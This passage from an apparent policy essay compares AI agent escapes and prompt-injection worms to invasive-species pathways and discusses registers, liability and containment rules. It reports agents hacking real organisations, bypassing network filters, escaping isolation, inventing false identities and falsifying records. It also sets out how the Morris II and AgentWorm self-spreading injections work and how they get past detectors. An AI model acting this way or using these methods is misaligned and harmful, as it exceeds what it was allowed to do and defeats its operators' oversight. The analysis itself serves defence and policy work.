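Other descriptions avoid choosing between the two. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", which recalls stories of genies who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Both descriptions suit an agent that pursues its assigned goal by unwanted means, though "genie" fits less well when the agent also falsifies its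 records.

### How far "escape" fits

Security engineers use "sandbox escape" to mean that a program broke through a barrier. Meta could therefore say that its case involved no sandbox escape, because the barrier at Irregular was missing. Biologists use "escape" more broadly, to include escapes caused by negligence. In that sense, the misconfigured tests and the Hugging Face attack both count, because the operators meant to confine the agents in both cases.

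The comparison is weaker for what happened next. A mink has to leave the farm before it can kill a neighbour's hens, but OpenAI's agents did their damage at Hugging Face while the model was still running on OpenAI's computers. The models at Irregular also attacked from a distance. The reordered key classifies agents by how they got to where they now run, and these agents had not moved. "Escape" describes how they got past the intended boundary, but it exaggerates how far they got from their operators' control.

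At Trajectory Labs, the agents had no boundary to escape from until the researchers gave them a local copy of the website. If the second-hand account is accurate, some agents then broke out by getting back to the real site. Whether OpenAI's agents on government websites crossed a boundary depends on what restrictions applied to them.

AISI's agents did not escape in either sense. They were like a sheepdog that attacks a neighbour's flock while working on an open hill. The owner still has the dog and can call it back, but may have trained it badly or sent it out without enough supervision. Biologists' pathway categories don't cover this kind of harm, because they describe how animals get out of people's keeping.

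## Containment duties and responsibility for escapes

Regulators have an advantage with escapes that they lack with stowaways, because somebody owned the animal. Hulme and colleagues say that to use this advantage, regulators must know who keeps the animals and where, set rules for how they are kept, and have inspectors enforce those rules. Anyone who finds an escaped animal must also be able to trace its owner, and the owner must be held responsible for negligence.

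The EU's 2014 regulation on invasive species requires a research institute that wants to keep a listed species to have a permit and closed facilities, mark the animals where appropriate, and have a plan for eradicating any that escape. A company that tests AI agents on hacking tasks works under much looser rules.

### Who keeps what, and where

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. Officials will get the companies' names but not their "premises", meaning the tests under way, the machines running them and the evaluators in charge. Neither New York nor the EU keeps a public register of tests.

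Such a register would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. With a list of current hacking tests, officials could have called a handful of companies. Each test site could have one entry listing the developer, the evaluator, the type of task and an emergency contact. Registering every test run would be pointless, because a single developer may carry out more than 100,000. The register would have to be confidential, because thieves could use it to find powerful models running without their usual safeguards.

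### Conditions of keeping, and who checks them

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are the closest thing to a containment standard, and they are voluntary. California's law requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but each developer decides what rules its framework sets for test environments.

The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk do not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so they may not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. This exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A lawyer could argue that a test that reached real companies by mistake took place in such conditions, although the Act's definition seems meant for planned trials.

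Outside checks on AI developers depend on the developers' own promises. In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies agreed to internal controls and an external auditor, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" had proposed embedded evaluators, people from an independent organisation who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

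METR's investigators came to OpenAI only after the damage had occurred. An embedded evaluator might have been present on 27 June, when staff looked at a misbehaving run and let it continue. The evaluator could have objected, but could have stopped the run only if the agreement gave them that power.

In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens commends OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing incident reports, but says that outsiders cannot fully verify the timeline or tell whether the companies left anything out. He also asks how anyone can ensure that developers use the safety mechanisms available to them. Outside evaluators could help with both problems, but Irregular was an outside evaluator, and its test environments were faulty.

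### Tracing an agent to its owner

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that running instances of AI systems carry identifiers, so that people who interact with an instance can look up information about it. The EU requires systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, but not to name their operator.

An identifier works well for an agent that follows the rules. But unlike a mink, which cannot remove its own microchip, an agent that can invent false identities can also leave off its identifier. AISI's agent invented several false identities to get its code accepted.

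Most of the tracing in 2026 began with the developers, as OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records for victims. A gamekeeper who finds a mink works in the opposite direction and looks for the farm it came from. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic went through hundreds of millions of transcripts.

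These searches were possible only because the models had run on computers the developers could monitor, which would not be true after a full escape.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC, adds that the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, and only then went to a minister and to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

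OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had changed its practice and had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

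The email came 84 days after the breach. Since OpenAI found out no earlier than 1 August, it was unaware of the breach for at least 44 of those days. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could therefore have shortened the delay by at most 40 days. It would also give a company a reason not to look for breaches. A duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to search, for example by reviewing the transcripts of every hacking test within a fixed time.

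Laws on data breaches usually put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data. In this case, that was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, which had not noticed anything. The newer AI laws put that duty on the developer, but they were written to address far worse harm.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed after discovery | Would it cover a breach like this one? |
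|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not; nobody was hurt, and there is no report that the agent deceived OpenAI |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Binding | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Probably not; it requires serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights |
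| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting duties begin in January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, for similar reasons |
| Australia's planned law | Proposal | Not decided | Yes, if it follows the review's wording |

In September, Albanese ordered the review listed in the last row. On 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations, though the government did not publish the review's findings. The headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) is firmer than the recommendation itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this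 creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can impose large penalties.

Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to report. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this at the October hearings and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

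The review also suggests protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how officials may use what a company tells them about a cyber attack. This protection makes early reports more likely, and it does victims little harm as long as they can still sue.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered this. The federal police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking laws generally require that somebody intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI did. The review therefore asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge to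 be criminally liable, since AI companies are too rich for fines to matter. Albanese called this breach minor in terms of personal privacy, and OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for it.

### Investigations and pauses

Axios reported in September that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers since before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the attack.

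OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their own work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

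The next escape at OpenAI came on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead links this pause to the agents that had probed American government sites. OpenAI also postponed the launch of a new model a few days after the Australian breaches became public, Știrile ProTV reports.

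An inspector who finds a broken fence can close a fur farm until the owner repairs it. No inspector ordered these pauses, so each company decided what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. The September breakout came 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest run, which suggests the company restarted too early, although the agent that escaped may have belonged to a different run.

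Governments can order a stop when a law allows it, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June under export controls. But those controls cover who has access to a model, not how safely its developer contains it.

### When an outside evaluator makes the mistake

Anthropic's models broke into real companies from test environments that Irregular had connected to the internet by mistake. If one of those companies had lost $1 million, who should have paid?

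Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Irregular is the obvious defendant, and Anthropic could say it hired a specialist and relied on it. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the damage. Many legal systems apply this rule to people who keep dangerous wild animals.

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held that anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes keeps it there at their own risk. In 1860, water from the mill owner John Rylands' new reservoir had flooded a neighbour's coal mine because the contractors who built the reservoir had not sealed some old shafts underneath. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he still had to pay for the damage.

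English courts have since narrowed the rule, and Australia's High Court abandoned it in 1994. As a compromise, the Australian court held that someone who introduces a dangerous activity must see that reasonable care is taken and cannot pass this duty on to a contractor.

| Rule | If the evaluator was careless | If nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The evaluator pays | The victim bears the loss |
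| A duty the developer cannot delegate | The developer pays and can claim the money back from the evaluator | The victim bears the loss |
| Strict liability | The developer pays and can claim the money back from the evaluator | The developer pays |

Suppose a proper check of a test environment costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of a break-in causing $1 million of damage from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The check prevents $40,000 of damage on average, so skipping it would be negligent. After the check, the remaining risk still costs $10,000 per test on average. Negligence law leaves third parties to bear that cost, whereas strict liability puts it on the developer, who would then cancel any test worth less than $10,000 to the company after paying for the check.

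The best argument against strict liability is that it could discourage hacking tests that benefit everyone else much more than the developer. Developers run these tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it, and they might run fewer if the tests became more expensive. That would be a serious drawback if strict liability covered only evaluations. But if it also covered training and commercial use, where a dangerous model can do the same damage, a developer would save little by skipping the tests and might pay more later.

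Strict liability on the developer, with a right to recover from a careless evaluator, seems the best of the three. The victim does not have to prove what went wrong inside a test that only the two companies can see. The developer chose the evaluator, can write checks and insurance into the contract, and is more likely to be able to pay a large claim. It also trained the model, whose conduct contributed to the damage. A court dividing damages between the two companies could consider that Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising its target as real.

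This reasoning doesn't extend to a researcher who rents a commercial model for an experiment the developer knows nothing about. The researcher is then the keeper and should be the one to pay.

A liability rule works only if victims know they have a claim, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If only one victim in three finds out, a developer pays on average for a third of the damage it causes, even under strict liability. The duty to notify victims therefore matters as much as the choice between the two liability rules.

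### Agents with no owner to sue

A personal agent that its owner has forgotten may have no responsible keeper. *Python Hunting* (2025), by the American lawyers Kerri Lynn Stone and Joshua Stone, compares abandoned physical machines controlled by AI to the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades, which probably descend from a few pets that people released before 1985. Florida cannot sue those owners because nobody knows who they were, and no owner could have paid for the damage anyway.

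Stone and Stone give the example of a driverless taxi that keeps running after its owner loses interest in it. It could go on collecting fares and paying for its own electricity indefinitely. A lawsuit helps the taxi's victims only if someone can trace a solvent owner, sell the hardware or claim on an insurance policy. Stone and Stone therefore want regulators to plan for the end of every such machine, with third parties shutting it down if it does not stop by itself. They also want a fund set up in advance to pay for bounties and repairs. Other measures they discuss include licences for makers and owners, tags on individual machines, kill switches and criminal penalties for uncontrolled release.

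The article covers only machines that affect the physical world, but an agent that does odd jobs online and pays for its own server is a close software counterpart to the taxi. The planned end would also work well for software. A hosting company could close an agent's account every 90 days unless a person renewed it, which would shut down most forgotten agents. It would not stop an agent running on hijacked computers, and the company would have to check that a person, not the agent, was renewing the account.

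Florida's bounties are harder to adapt. A hunter can hand in a dead snake, but someone who deletes a copy of an agent has little proof of it, and other copies may still be running. If the state paid $50 for each deleted copy, people would make copies in order to delete them. Florida also lets hunters kill pythons on public and private land, whereas a volunteer who broke into a stranger's server to remove an agent would probably be committing a crime. It would make more sense to pay for the first verified report of an abandoned agent and leave its removal to the machine's owner, much as software companies reward people who report security flaws.

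Paying into a fund in advance transfers best to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on finding the owner or seizing hardware. On the invented figures used earlier for open-weight models (ten abandoned agents per million downloads, at $50,000 each), a charge of 50 cents per download would cover the clean-up. Downloads are usually free and people can pass on copies privately, so it would be easier to collect the charge from hosting accounts that run agents. The fund could pay for routine clean-ups, but a single agent that did a billion dollars of damage would exhaust it.

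## Accidental spread through software, messages and shared infrastructure

Permits apply to whoever releases an agent, and containment duties apply to whoever keeps one. A company that installs an add-on without knowing what is inside it neither releases nor keeps an agent, and the same is true of an email provider that delivers whatever its customers send. Both can still bring harmful instructions to thousands of agents. The four remaining pathways cover such carriers, as well as spread from places already invaded.

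### The other four pathways

A contaminant travels in a particular good, which for AI agents could be a software package, a document or an extension that gives an agent a new skill. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of malware written as instructions to language models, describes a demonstration called AgentHopper that spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories, the shared stores where programmers keep a project's files. An inspector would therefore know to check repositories for it.

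A stowaway can travel with any cargo, so its closest equivalents are harmful instructions sent over general channels such as email, calendars and agent messaging. The same survey includes an attack in which calendar invitations could make Google Assistant operate connected devices. People in every line of work receive invitations, so knowing the victim's occupation would help an inspector little, and a rule about how assistants handle invitations would help more.

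Hulme and colleagues define a corridor as infrastructure "without which spread would not be possible". By that definition, a memory store or folder that two agent systems both read would be a corridor if nothing could pass between them without it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports transmission between different agent frameworks through files that the agents save and later reread.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses invented figures to show that one such connection can make a large difference. In the example, there are two kinds of agent, and an infected agent of either kind infects fewer than one other of its own kind on average, so the infection would die out in each group separately. Once the two groups can infect each other, infections grow by about 9 per cent a round. Isolating the agents and limiting what they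 can store shrinks each round of infections to 38 per cent of the size of the one before.

Unaided spread is movement onward from a compromised system over the ordinary internet.

| Pathway | Match for AI agents | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminant | Harmful instructions or code in a particular package, extension or document | The registry or marketplace that distributes it |
| Stowaway | Harmful instructions sent over a general channel | The service that carries the message, and the operator of the agent that reads it |
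| Corridor | A standing connection between agent systems | The owner of the connection |
| Unaided spread | Movement onward from a compromised system | The owners of the systems it could reach next |

The comparison with mussel larvae, which nobody puts in a ballast tank on purpose, is imperfect because somebody usually writes a harmful instruction deliberately. Only the carriers spread it by accident. There are exceptions, such as the agent in AISI's tests that left public messages which later agents followed, although no human had wanted it to leave them.

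### Where contaminant and stowaway merge

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's categories, a beetle larva in a plank imported for sale is a contaminant of the timber trade. The same larva in the same kind of wood is a stowaway if the wood is a pallet under a crate of machine parts, because the scheme treats wood packaging as part of the transport.

Software has many more cases like this. Suppose an agent in a group chat recommends an extension, another agent installs it, and the extension contains a harmful instruction. The instruction travelled in a particular product, which makes it a contaminant. But the recommendation came over a general channel and could have accompanied any extension, which fits the stowaway category. Even complete logs might not give investigators a reason to prefer one label.

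The label matters only if it decides which rule applies. A rule that covers the carrier regardless of its contents works for both pathways, so it is safer when nobody can tell the pathways apart.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested whether an instruction could spread by itself between AI email assistants. They named the instruction Morris II after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted the early internet in 1988.

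Researchers tested an assistant that stored its user's emails. Before drafting an email, it searched the stored ones for relevant messages and gave them to the model as background. One stored email contained an instruction for the model to copy the instruction itself into the draft, along with private information from other emails. If the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant would store the instruction too.

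The researchers used 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public. They planted the harmful email in each mailbox and had the assistant write 3,000 messages: 1,000 from a subject line alone, 1,000 by expanding a short draft and 1,000 as replies. When the model was given 20 stored emails at a time, about one in five replies and expanded drafts leaked something private and repeated the instruction word for word. Messages written from a subject line did so less often, because the search found the harmful email less often.

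In a separate test, the model always saw the harmful email, and each mailbox passed its output to the next. The instruction kept working in more than 90 per cent of cases up to the eleventh mailbox, but in only 40 to 80 per cent by the twentieth. These figures are probably too low, because the test counted an instruction the model had reworded as a failure even if it would still have worked.

Morris II is a stowaway because it spreads by email, a general channel, but the contents of the mail also mattered. In one setting, the search found the harmful email 77 per cent of the time when it opened with a paragraph about Enron, and less than 20 per cent when it opened with a greeting. An instruction that works best in one company's mail is somewhat like a contaminant, which is defined by its connection with its cargo.

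Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, which compares each draft with the emails the model has just read and flags the draft if too much of the text is the same. In their main test, it caught every copy of the instruction and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of ordinary emails. They had not tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

A later public version of the detector did much worse in an independent test reported in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao passed a harmless arithmetic instruction along chains of three agents and counted it as spreading if the last two both carried it out. The instruction spread in 19 of 72 chains with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the detector missed 8 of those 19. Repeated text is also a poor sign of infection when people often ask for it. The detector flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including every one that correctly quoted a message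 or reused a template as the user asked.

GPT-6.1 Sol did not pass the instruction on in any of its 72 chains. Sol could do some reasoning before answering and Luna could do none, so the settings may explain this result as much as the model does.

The Morris II experiment took place entirely in a laboratory, using an assistant the researchers had written and models that are now old. The researchers also assumed that users would send whatever the assistant drafted. A user who read the draft first would probably notice a list of private details at the bottom.

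### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network instead of a homemade assistant. Morris II could act only when a search happened to find it, whereas AgentWorm's instruction enters a settings file that the agent reads every time it starts. A trial counted as a success only if the instruction entered that file, ran after a restart and then was sent to another agent.

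The researchers ran 50 trials for each of the 45 combinations of three routes, three harmful tasks and five models. Of the 2,250 trials, 63 per cent succeeded.

| Route | Closest pathway | Success, all models | Average chain, out of a possible five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill package from a marketplace | Contaminant | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct message from another agent | Stowaway | 55% | 3.0 |
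| Web page | Either, depending on the page | 51% | 4.1 |

Chains of direct messages were shorter because each model reworded the instruction slightly, which gradually weakened it, whereas packages and web pages carried exact copies. Success ranged from 84 per cent with the most compliant model to 40 per cent with the most resistant, Kimi K2.5, though skill packages worked on Kimi in about half the trials. No agent removed the instruction once it was in the settings file, and it survived five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked.

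On the four models used to test defences, attacks had an average success rate of 65 per cent with no defence in place. Adding general advice about caution to the agent's instructions reduced this to 55 per cent. The most specific warning, that the agent must never change its own settings at the request of outsiders, reduced it to 37 per cent.

Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the harmful task every time, but the instruction still entered the settings file in 75 per cent of trials and spread to other agents in 70 per cent. The agents that spread it seemed to their owners to be working normally.

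OpenClaw's built-in isolation reduced every measure to zero. It confines the agent's tools to a temporary container and discards any changes when the session ends, so the instruction never reaches the real settings file. This works regardless of how the instruction is worded or which route it takes. However, it also discards changes the owner might have wanted, such as the agent's adjustments to its own settings.

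Hardly any operators seem to use isolation, though the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files posted publicly on GitHub, and none of the 82 readable ones had isolation switched on. Most were templates or backups, and only 14 came from active deployments. Even if those 14 were a random sample, finding none with isolation would be compatible with a true share as high as 23 per cent. The sample is also biased, because careful operators are less likely to publish their configuration files.

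In 29 of the 36 backups, reaching the agent required a login, so the owners had thought about security. This suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation. A login keeps out strangers, but the instruction arrives through packages and messages that the agent accepts after the owner has logged in.

AgentWorm would probably spread more slowly on a real network. The test agents had no other traffic to handle and no people watching them, and the researchers infected the first agent themselves. However, Hermes Agent shares OpenClaw's weakness. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57 per cent of trials on Hermes Agent, compared with 91 per cent for the same route and model on OpenClaw.

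Matsuoka looked for a real case in which someone had planted hidden instructions across many agents, activated them and caused widespread destruction, and had found none by 5 August 2026.

### Does an agent spread, or only an instruction?

In both experiments, only the text of the instruction moved, passing between agents like a parasite while the agents stayed where they were. "Contaminant" and "stowaway" describe the instruction's arrival well, but they are little help in explaining how an agent moves from one place to another.

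An infected agent no longer does what its owner says. The owner can still switch it off, but may see no reason to, and doing so leaves the instruction in all the other infected agents.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment that did involve a spreading agent, a worm built around a language model, which its makers tested in a contained virtual network. The worm generated a different attack for each machine it found, then copied itself there. According to the team's blog, CleverHans, it needs only an open-weight model on a single graphics processor and keeps running on computing power stolen from its victims. No developer could cut it off, because it uses no commercial AI service.

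Outside a laboratory, that worm would be a fully uncontrolled agent. Its spread would count as unaided, since nobody carries it and it needs no special connection. Checks on packages and messages would do little to stop it. Its targets would have to fix their weaknesses before it reached them, and the researchers warn that a worm able to exploit newly published flaws within days could outpace many organisations' repairs.

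A host can also produce a new agent by following an instruction to start one, as in the earlier example of the hobbyist's coding agent. Rules on carriers therefore help somewhat against spreading agents, but they are mainly useful for controlling parasites.

### How ballast water and wood packaging rules work

A ship carrying little cargo takes on ballast water to stay stable. When it loads again, often in another ocean, it pumps out the water and any organisms that survived the voyage.

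Governments adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004, but it took effect only on 8 September 2017, after enough countries with enough shipping had joined. At first, many ships could comply by exchanging coastal ballast water for water from the open sea. Since 8 September 2024, ships covered by the convention have generally had to discharge fewer than 10 living organisms per cubic metre that are at least 50 micrometres across, and fewer than 10 per millilitre that are between 10 and 50 micrometres. Separate limits apply to cholera bacteria and two other groups of microbes.

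Apart from those microbes, the limits ignore what the organisms are. A zebra mussel larva counts the same as a harmless shrimp.

The ship has to comply with ballast water rules, although its owner didn't choose the organisms and gains nothing from them. It carries a certificate, a management plan and a record of every discharge. Port officials can inspect these, sample the water and detain the ship without proving that any species settled or did damage. Samplers have still found more organisms than the limit allows in water from ships with approved treatment equipment.

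A 2002 standard called ISPM 15 covers wood packaging. Packaging makers heat the wood until its core has been at 56°C for 30 minutes, or use another approved treatment such as fumigation. They then stamp each pallet or crate with a mark that shows the country, the producer and the treatment. An importing country can refuse, treat or destroy packaging that lacks the mark. Robert Haack and colleagues estimated in 2014 that infestation of wood packaging entering the United States had fallen by 36 to 52 per cent after the country adopted the standard.

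### Equivalent rules for AI

The ballast rule limits what a ship may discharge, whereas the wood rule prescribes how the wood must be treated. A discharge limit would be very hard to apply to messages, because the same sentence may be harmless to one agent and harmful to another. Xiao argues that two identical exchanges can call for opposite decisions, depending on what the user had authorised, so no detector that sees only the text can always be right. A prescribed treatment, such as running an agent in isolation, is easier to check because an inspector doesn't have to judge any messages.

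The most direct equivalent of heat treatment is therefore a safe default. Zhang and colleagues want agent software to come with isolation switched on, so that operators who don't want it have to turn it off. The few organisations that publish agent software would then be responsible for setting up isolation, instead of tens of thousands of users. Some users will still turn it off. One OpenClaw operator stopped approving commands manually, which is a different safeguard, because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

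Registries and marketplaces could check every package. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, scans uploads for malware automatically but does not require a review. Zhang and colleagues recommend compulsory analysis of each package, limited permissions for installed skills and a digital signature from the publisher. Like the stamp on a pallet, a signature identifies who is responsible but does not prove that the contents are clean.

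A registry could also hold new packages for a day before agents can install them automatically. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour, so a hold would have kept it off all 15 systems if someone had still removed it that quickly. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, which attackers would try to use.

Email and messaging services are harder to regulate because a duty to scan every message for harmful instructions would invade users' privacy, a problem that ballast water doesn't raise. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what such services carry, and a service can't read messages that its users have encrypted end to end. It makes more sense to screen messages where the agent reads them, just as the ballast rule applies where the water leaves the ship. Platforms could still be required to label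 messages from agents, limit how fast one account can contact strangers, and warn recipients once they learn of an infection.

For corridors, the owner of a connection could restrict what crosses it. Xiao describes a system called CaMeL in which a separate model with no tools reads untrusted text and passes on only fixed fields. If two companies' purchasing agents exchange only dates, quantities and prices, their messages leave little room for an instruction. The companies would give up the convenience of letting the agents negotiate in ordinary language.

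*Invasion pathways at a crossroad* calls for "polluter pays" legislation and better enforcement. Duties on carriers can work even when nobody can identify the polluter. For example, a dental clinic suing over a corrupted record has to show where the instruction came from, but a regulator would only have to show that the marketplace had skipped its checks.

Such duties may be less fair to some carriers than to others. A shipowner charges for freight and can pass on the cost of treatment, while PyPI, the registry that Mythos 5 used, belongs to a non-profit foundation and distributes software for free. Companies that depend on free registries could be made to pay for the checks.

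### What passes at 99.9 per cent purity

Even good treatment lets many organisms through when volumes are high. Seed merchants measure purity by weight, so a tonne of certified seed at 99.9 per cent purity can contain a kilogram of other material. Most of that may be chaff and soil, but if a tenth of it is weed seed, at a milligram a seed, the tonne still contains 100,000 weed seeds. A ship that discharges 50,000 cubic metres of ballast water can release almost 500,000 of the larger organisms without breaking the limit.

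OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active agents in April 2026, according to the project's own figures. If each agent reads 100 messages a day, they read 4 million in total. If 99.9 per cent of those messages are free of harmful instructions, the agents still read 4,000 a day that contain one.

| Detector | Harmful messages that get through each day |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| Misses 8 in 19, as in Xiao's test | About 1,700 |
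| Misses 1 in 1,000 | 4 |

At the 1.5 per cent false-alarm rate that Cohen and colleagues measured, the detector would also raise about 60,000 false alarms a day, or three for every two agents. Even if it caught all 4,000 harmful messages, only about one alert in 16 would be real, and people tend to stop reading alerts when so few are real.

The number of messages and their purity are assumptions, but the problem remains at any plausible values. Most weed seeds die where they land, and many harmful messages would likewise reach agents that ignore them. Whether four harmful messages a day is tolerable depends on propagule pressure (how many arrive and how often) and on how many further agents each successful message infects.

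### Organisms that look for an untreated ship

An objection to this comparison is that mussel larvae enter whichever ship is pumping in water, rather than searching the harbour for one without treatment equipment. So if nine ships in ten treat their ballast perfectly, about nine-tenths of the larvae die.

If nine in ten marketplaces check their packages perfectly, an attacker can still choose to publish on the tenth. Customers of the other nine are safer, but the total number of infections may fall by much less than nine-tenths. Partial coverage is therefore less useful for AI than for shipping, where organisms don't choose their route, and a voluntary standard is likely to leave a gap where it does the most damage.

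The objection is weaker when applied to the instruction itself. Once Morris II is in an email, it goes wherever people send it and cannot look for a recipient with weak defences. A person or an agent does the searching beforehand, when writing the instruction and deciding where to put it. The adaptive worm, by contrast, studies each machine before attacking and keeps searching as it spreads.

Checks that look for known patterns are the most vulnerable to rewritten tasks. Hermes Agent's scanner blocked every one of AgentWorm's original harmful tasks, but flagged none of them after the researchers rewrote them. Isolation held up better in the tests because it doesn't depend on recognising harmful tasks.

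Isolation can have holes, though, and an agent may find them, while a larva inside a pallet can do nothing about being heated to 56°C. OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment in July. A rule that requires isolation would therefore also have to require regular attempts to break out of it, by testers at least as capable as the agents it is meant to stop.

In shipping, too, an exporter who wants to save money can look for a supplier of untreated pallets with forged treatment stamps. Port inspectors therefore open some stamped crates, and an AI regulator could likewise inspect some of the software packages that a marketplace has marked as checked.

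## How many introductions it takes for agents to sustain themselves

Biologists distinguish arrival from establishment, the point at which a population sustains itself without further introductions. A copy of an agent that starts up on a stranger's server has arrived, but it may be gone a week later because the server's rental has run out. Most alien populations die out before establishing. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* gives establishment rates of about 10 per cent for invasive weeds and up to 30 per cent for conservation programmes and biological control, where people choose a suitable site.

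The pathway affects the odds through propagule pressure, because it influences how many individuals arrive together and how often.

### Propagule pressure in biology

One hard winter or a shortage of mates can wipe out a small group, but a larger group or a second shipment makes that less likely. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a review that pooled results from plants and animals, found that larger introductions succeeded more often on average. The number introduced mattered most between 10 and 100 individuals.

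Below that range, extra individuals may hardly matter. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* covers 227 releases of two to ten birds. About 28 per cent succeeded, and releases of ten did no better than releases of two. Adding more individuals also stops helping eventually. In the simulated plant communities of *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, raising the number of arrivals to 100 a year produced no further successful invasions.

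People who release a species deliberately often release many animals, do so repeatedly and look after them. Australian officials bred cane toads and had released about 62,000 young ones by March 1937. A single escape usually involves a few animals that nobody looks after, but hundreds of fur farms or thousands of pet owners can each lose a few. A species that many people keep can therefore build up high propagule pressure without anyone meaning to release it.

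### Many single agents or one large group

Publishing weights leads to something like the pet owners' pattern. With the invented figures used earlier, a million downloads would leave about ten abandoned agents. They would be on different machines and unlikely to be in contact, so each counts as a separate introduction of one agent. If each had a 1 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 10 per cent for ten agents and more than 99 per cent for 500. This assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if they all run the same software with the same faults.

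A few companies control the closed models, and breakouts are rare compared with the number of test runs. But a single breakout can involve hundreds of agents, such as the roughly 700 that cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Fur farms, by contrast, usually lose mink a few at a time.

| Route | Agents per introduction | How often | Who looks after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned agents built on published weights | Usually one | Often, from many holders | Nobody |
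| Breakout from a closed test or deployment | Possibly hundreds | Rarely, from a few companies | Nobody on purpose, though the operator pays for the computers until it notices |
| Deliberate release of self-replicating agents | As many as the person can afford | As often as the person likes | The person who released them |

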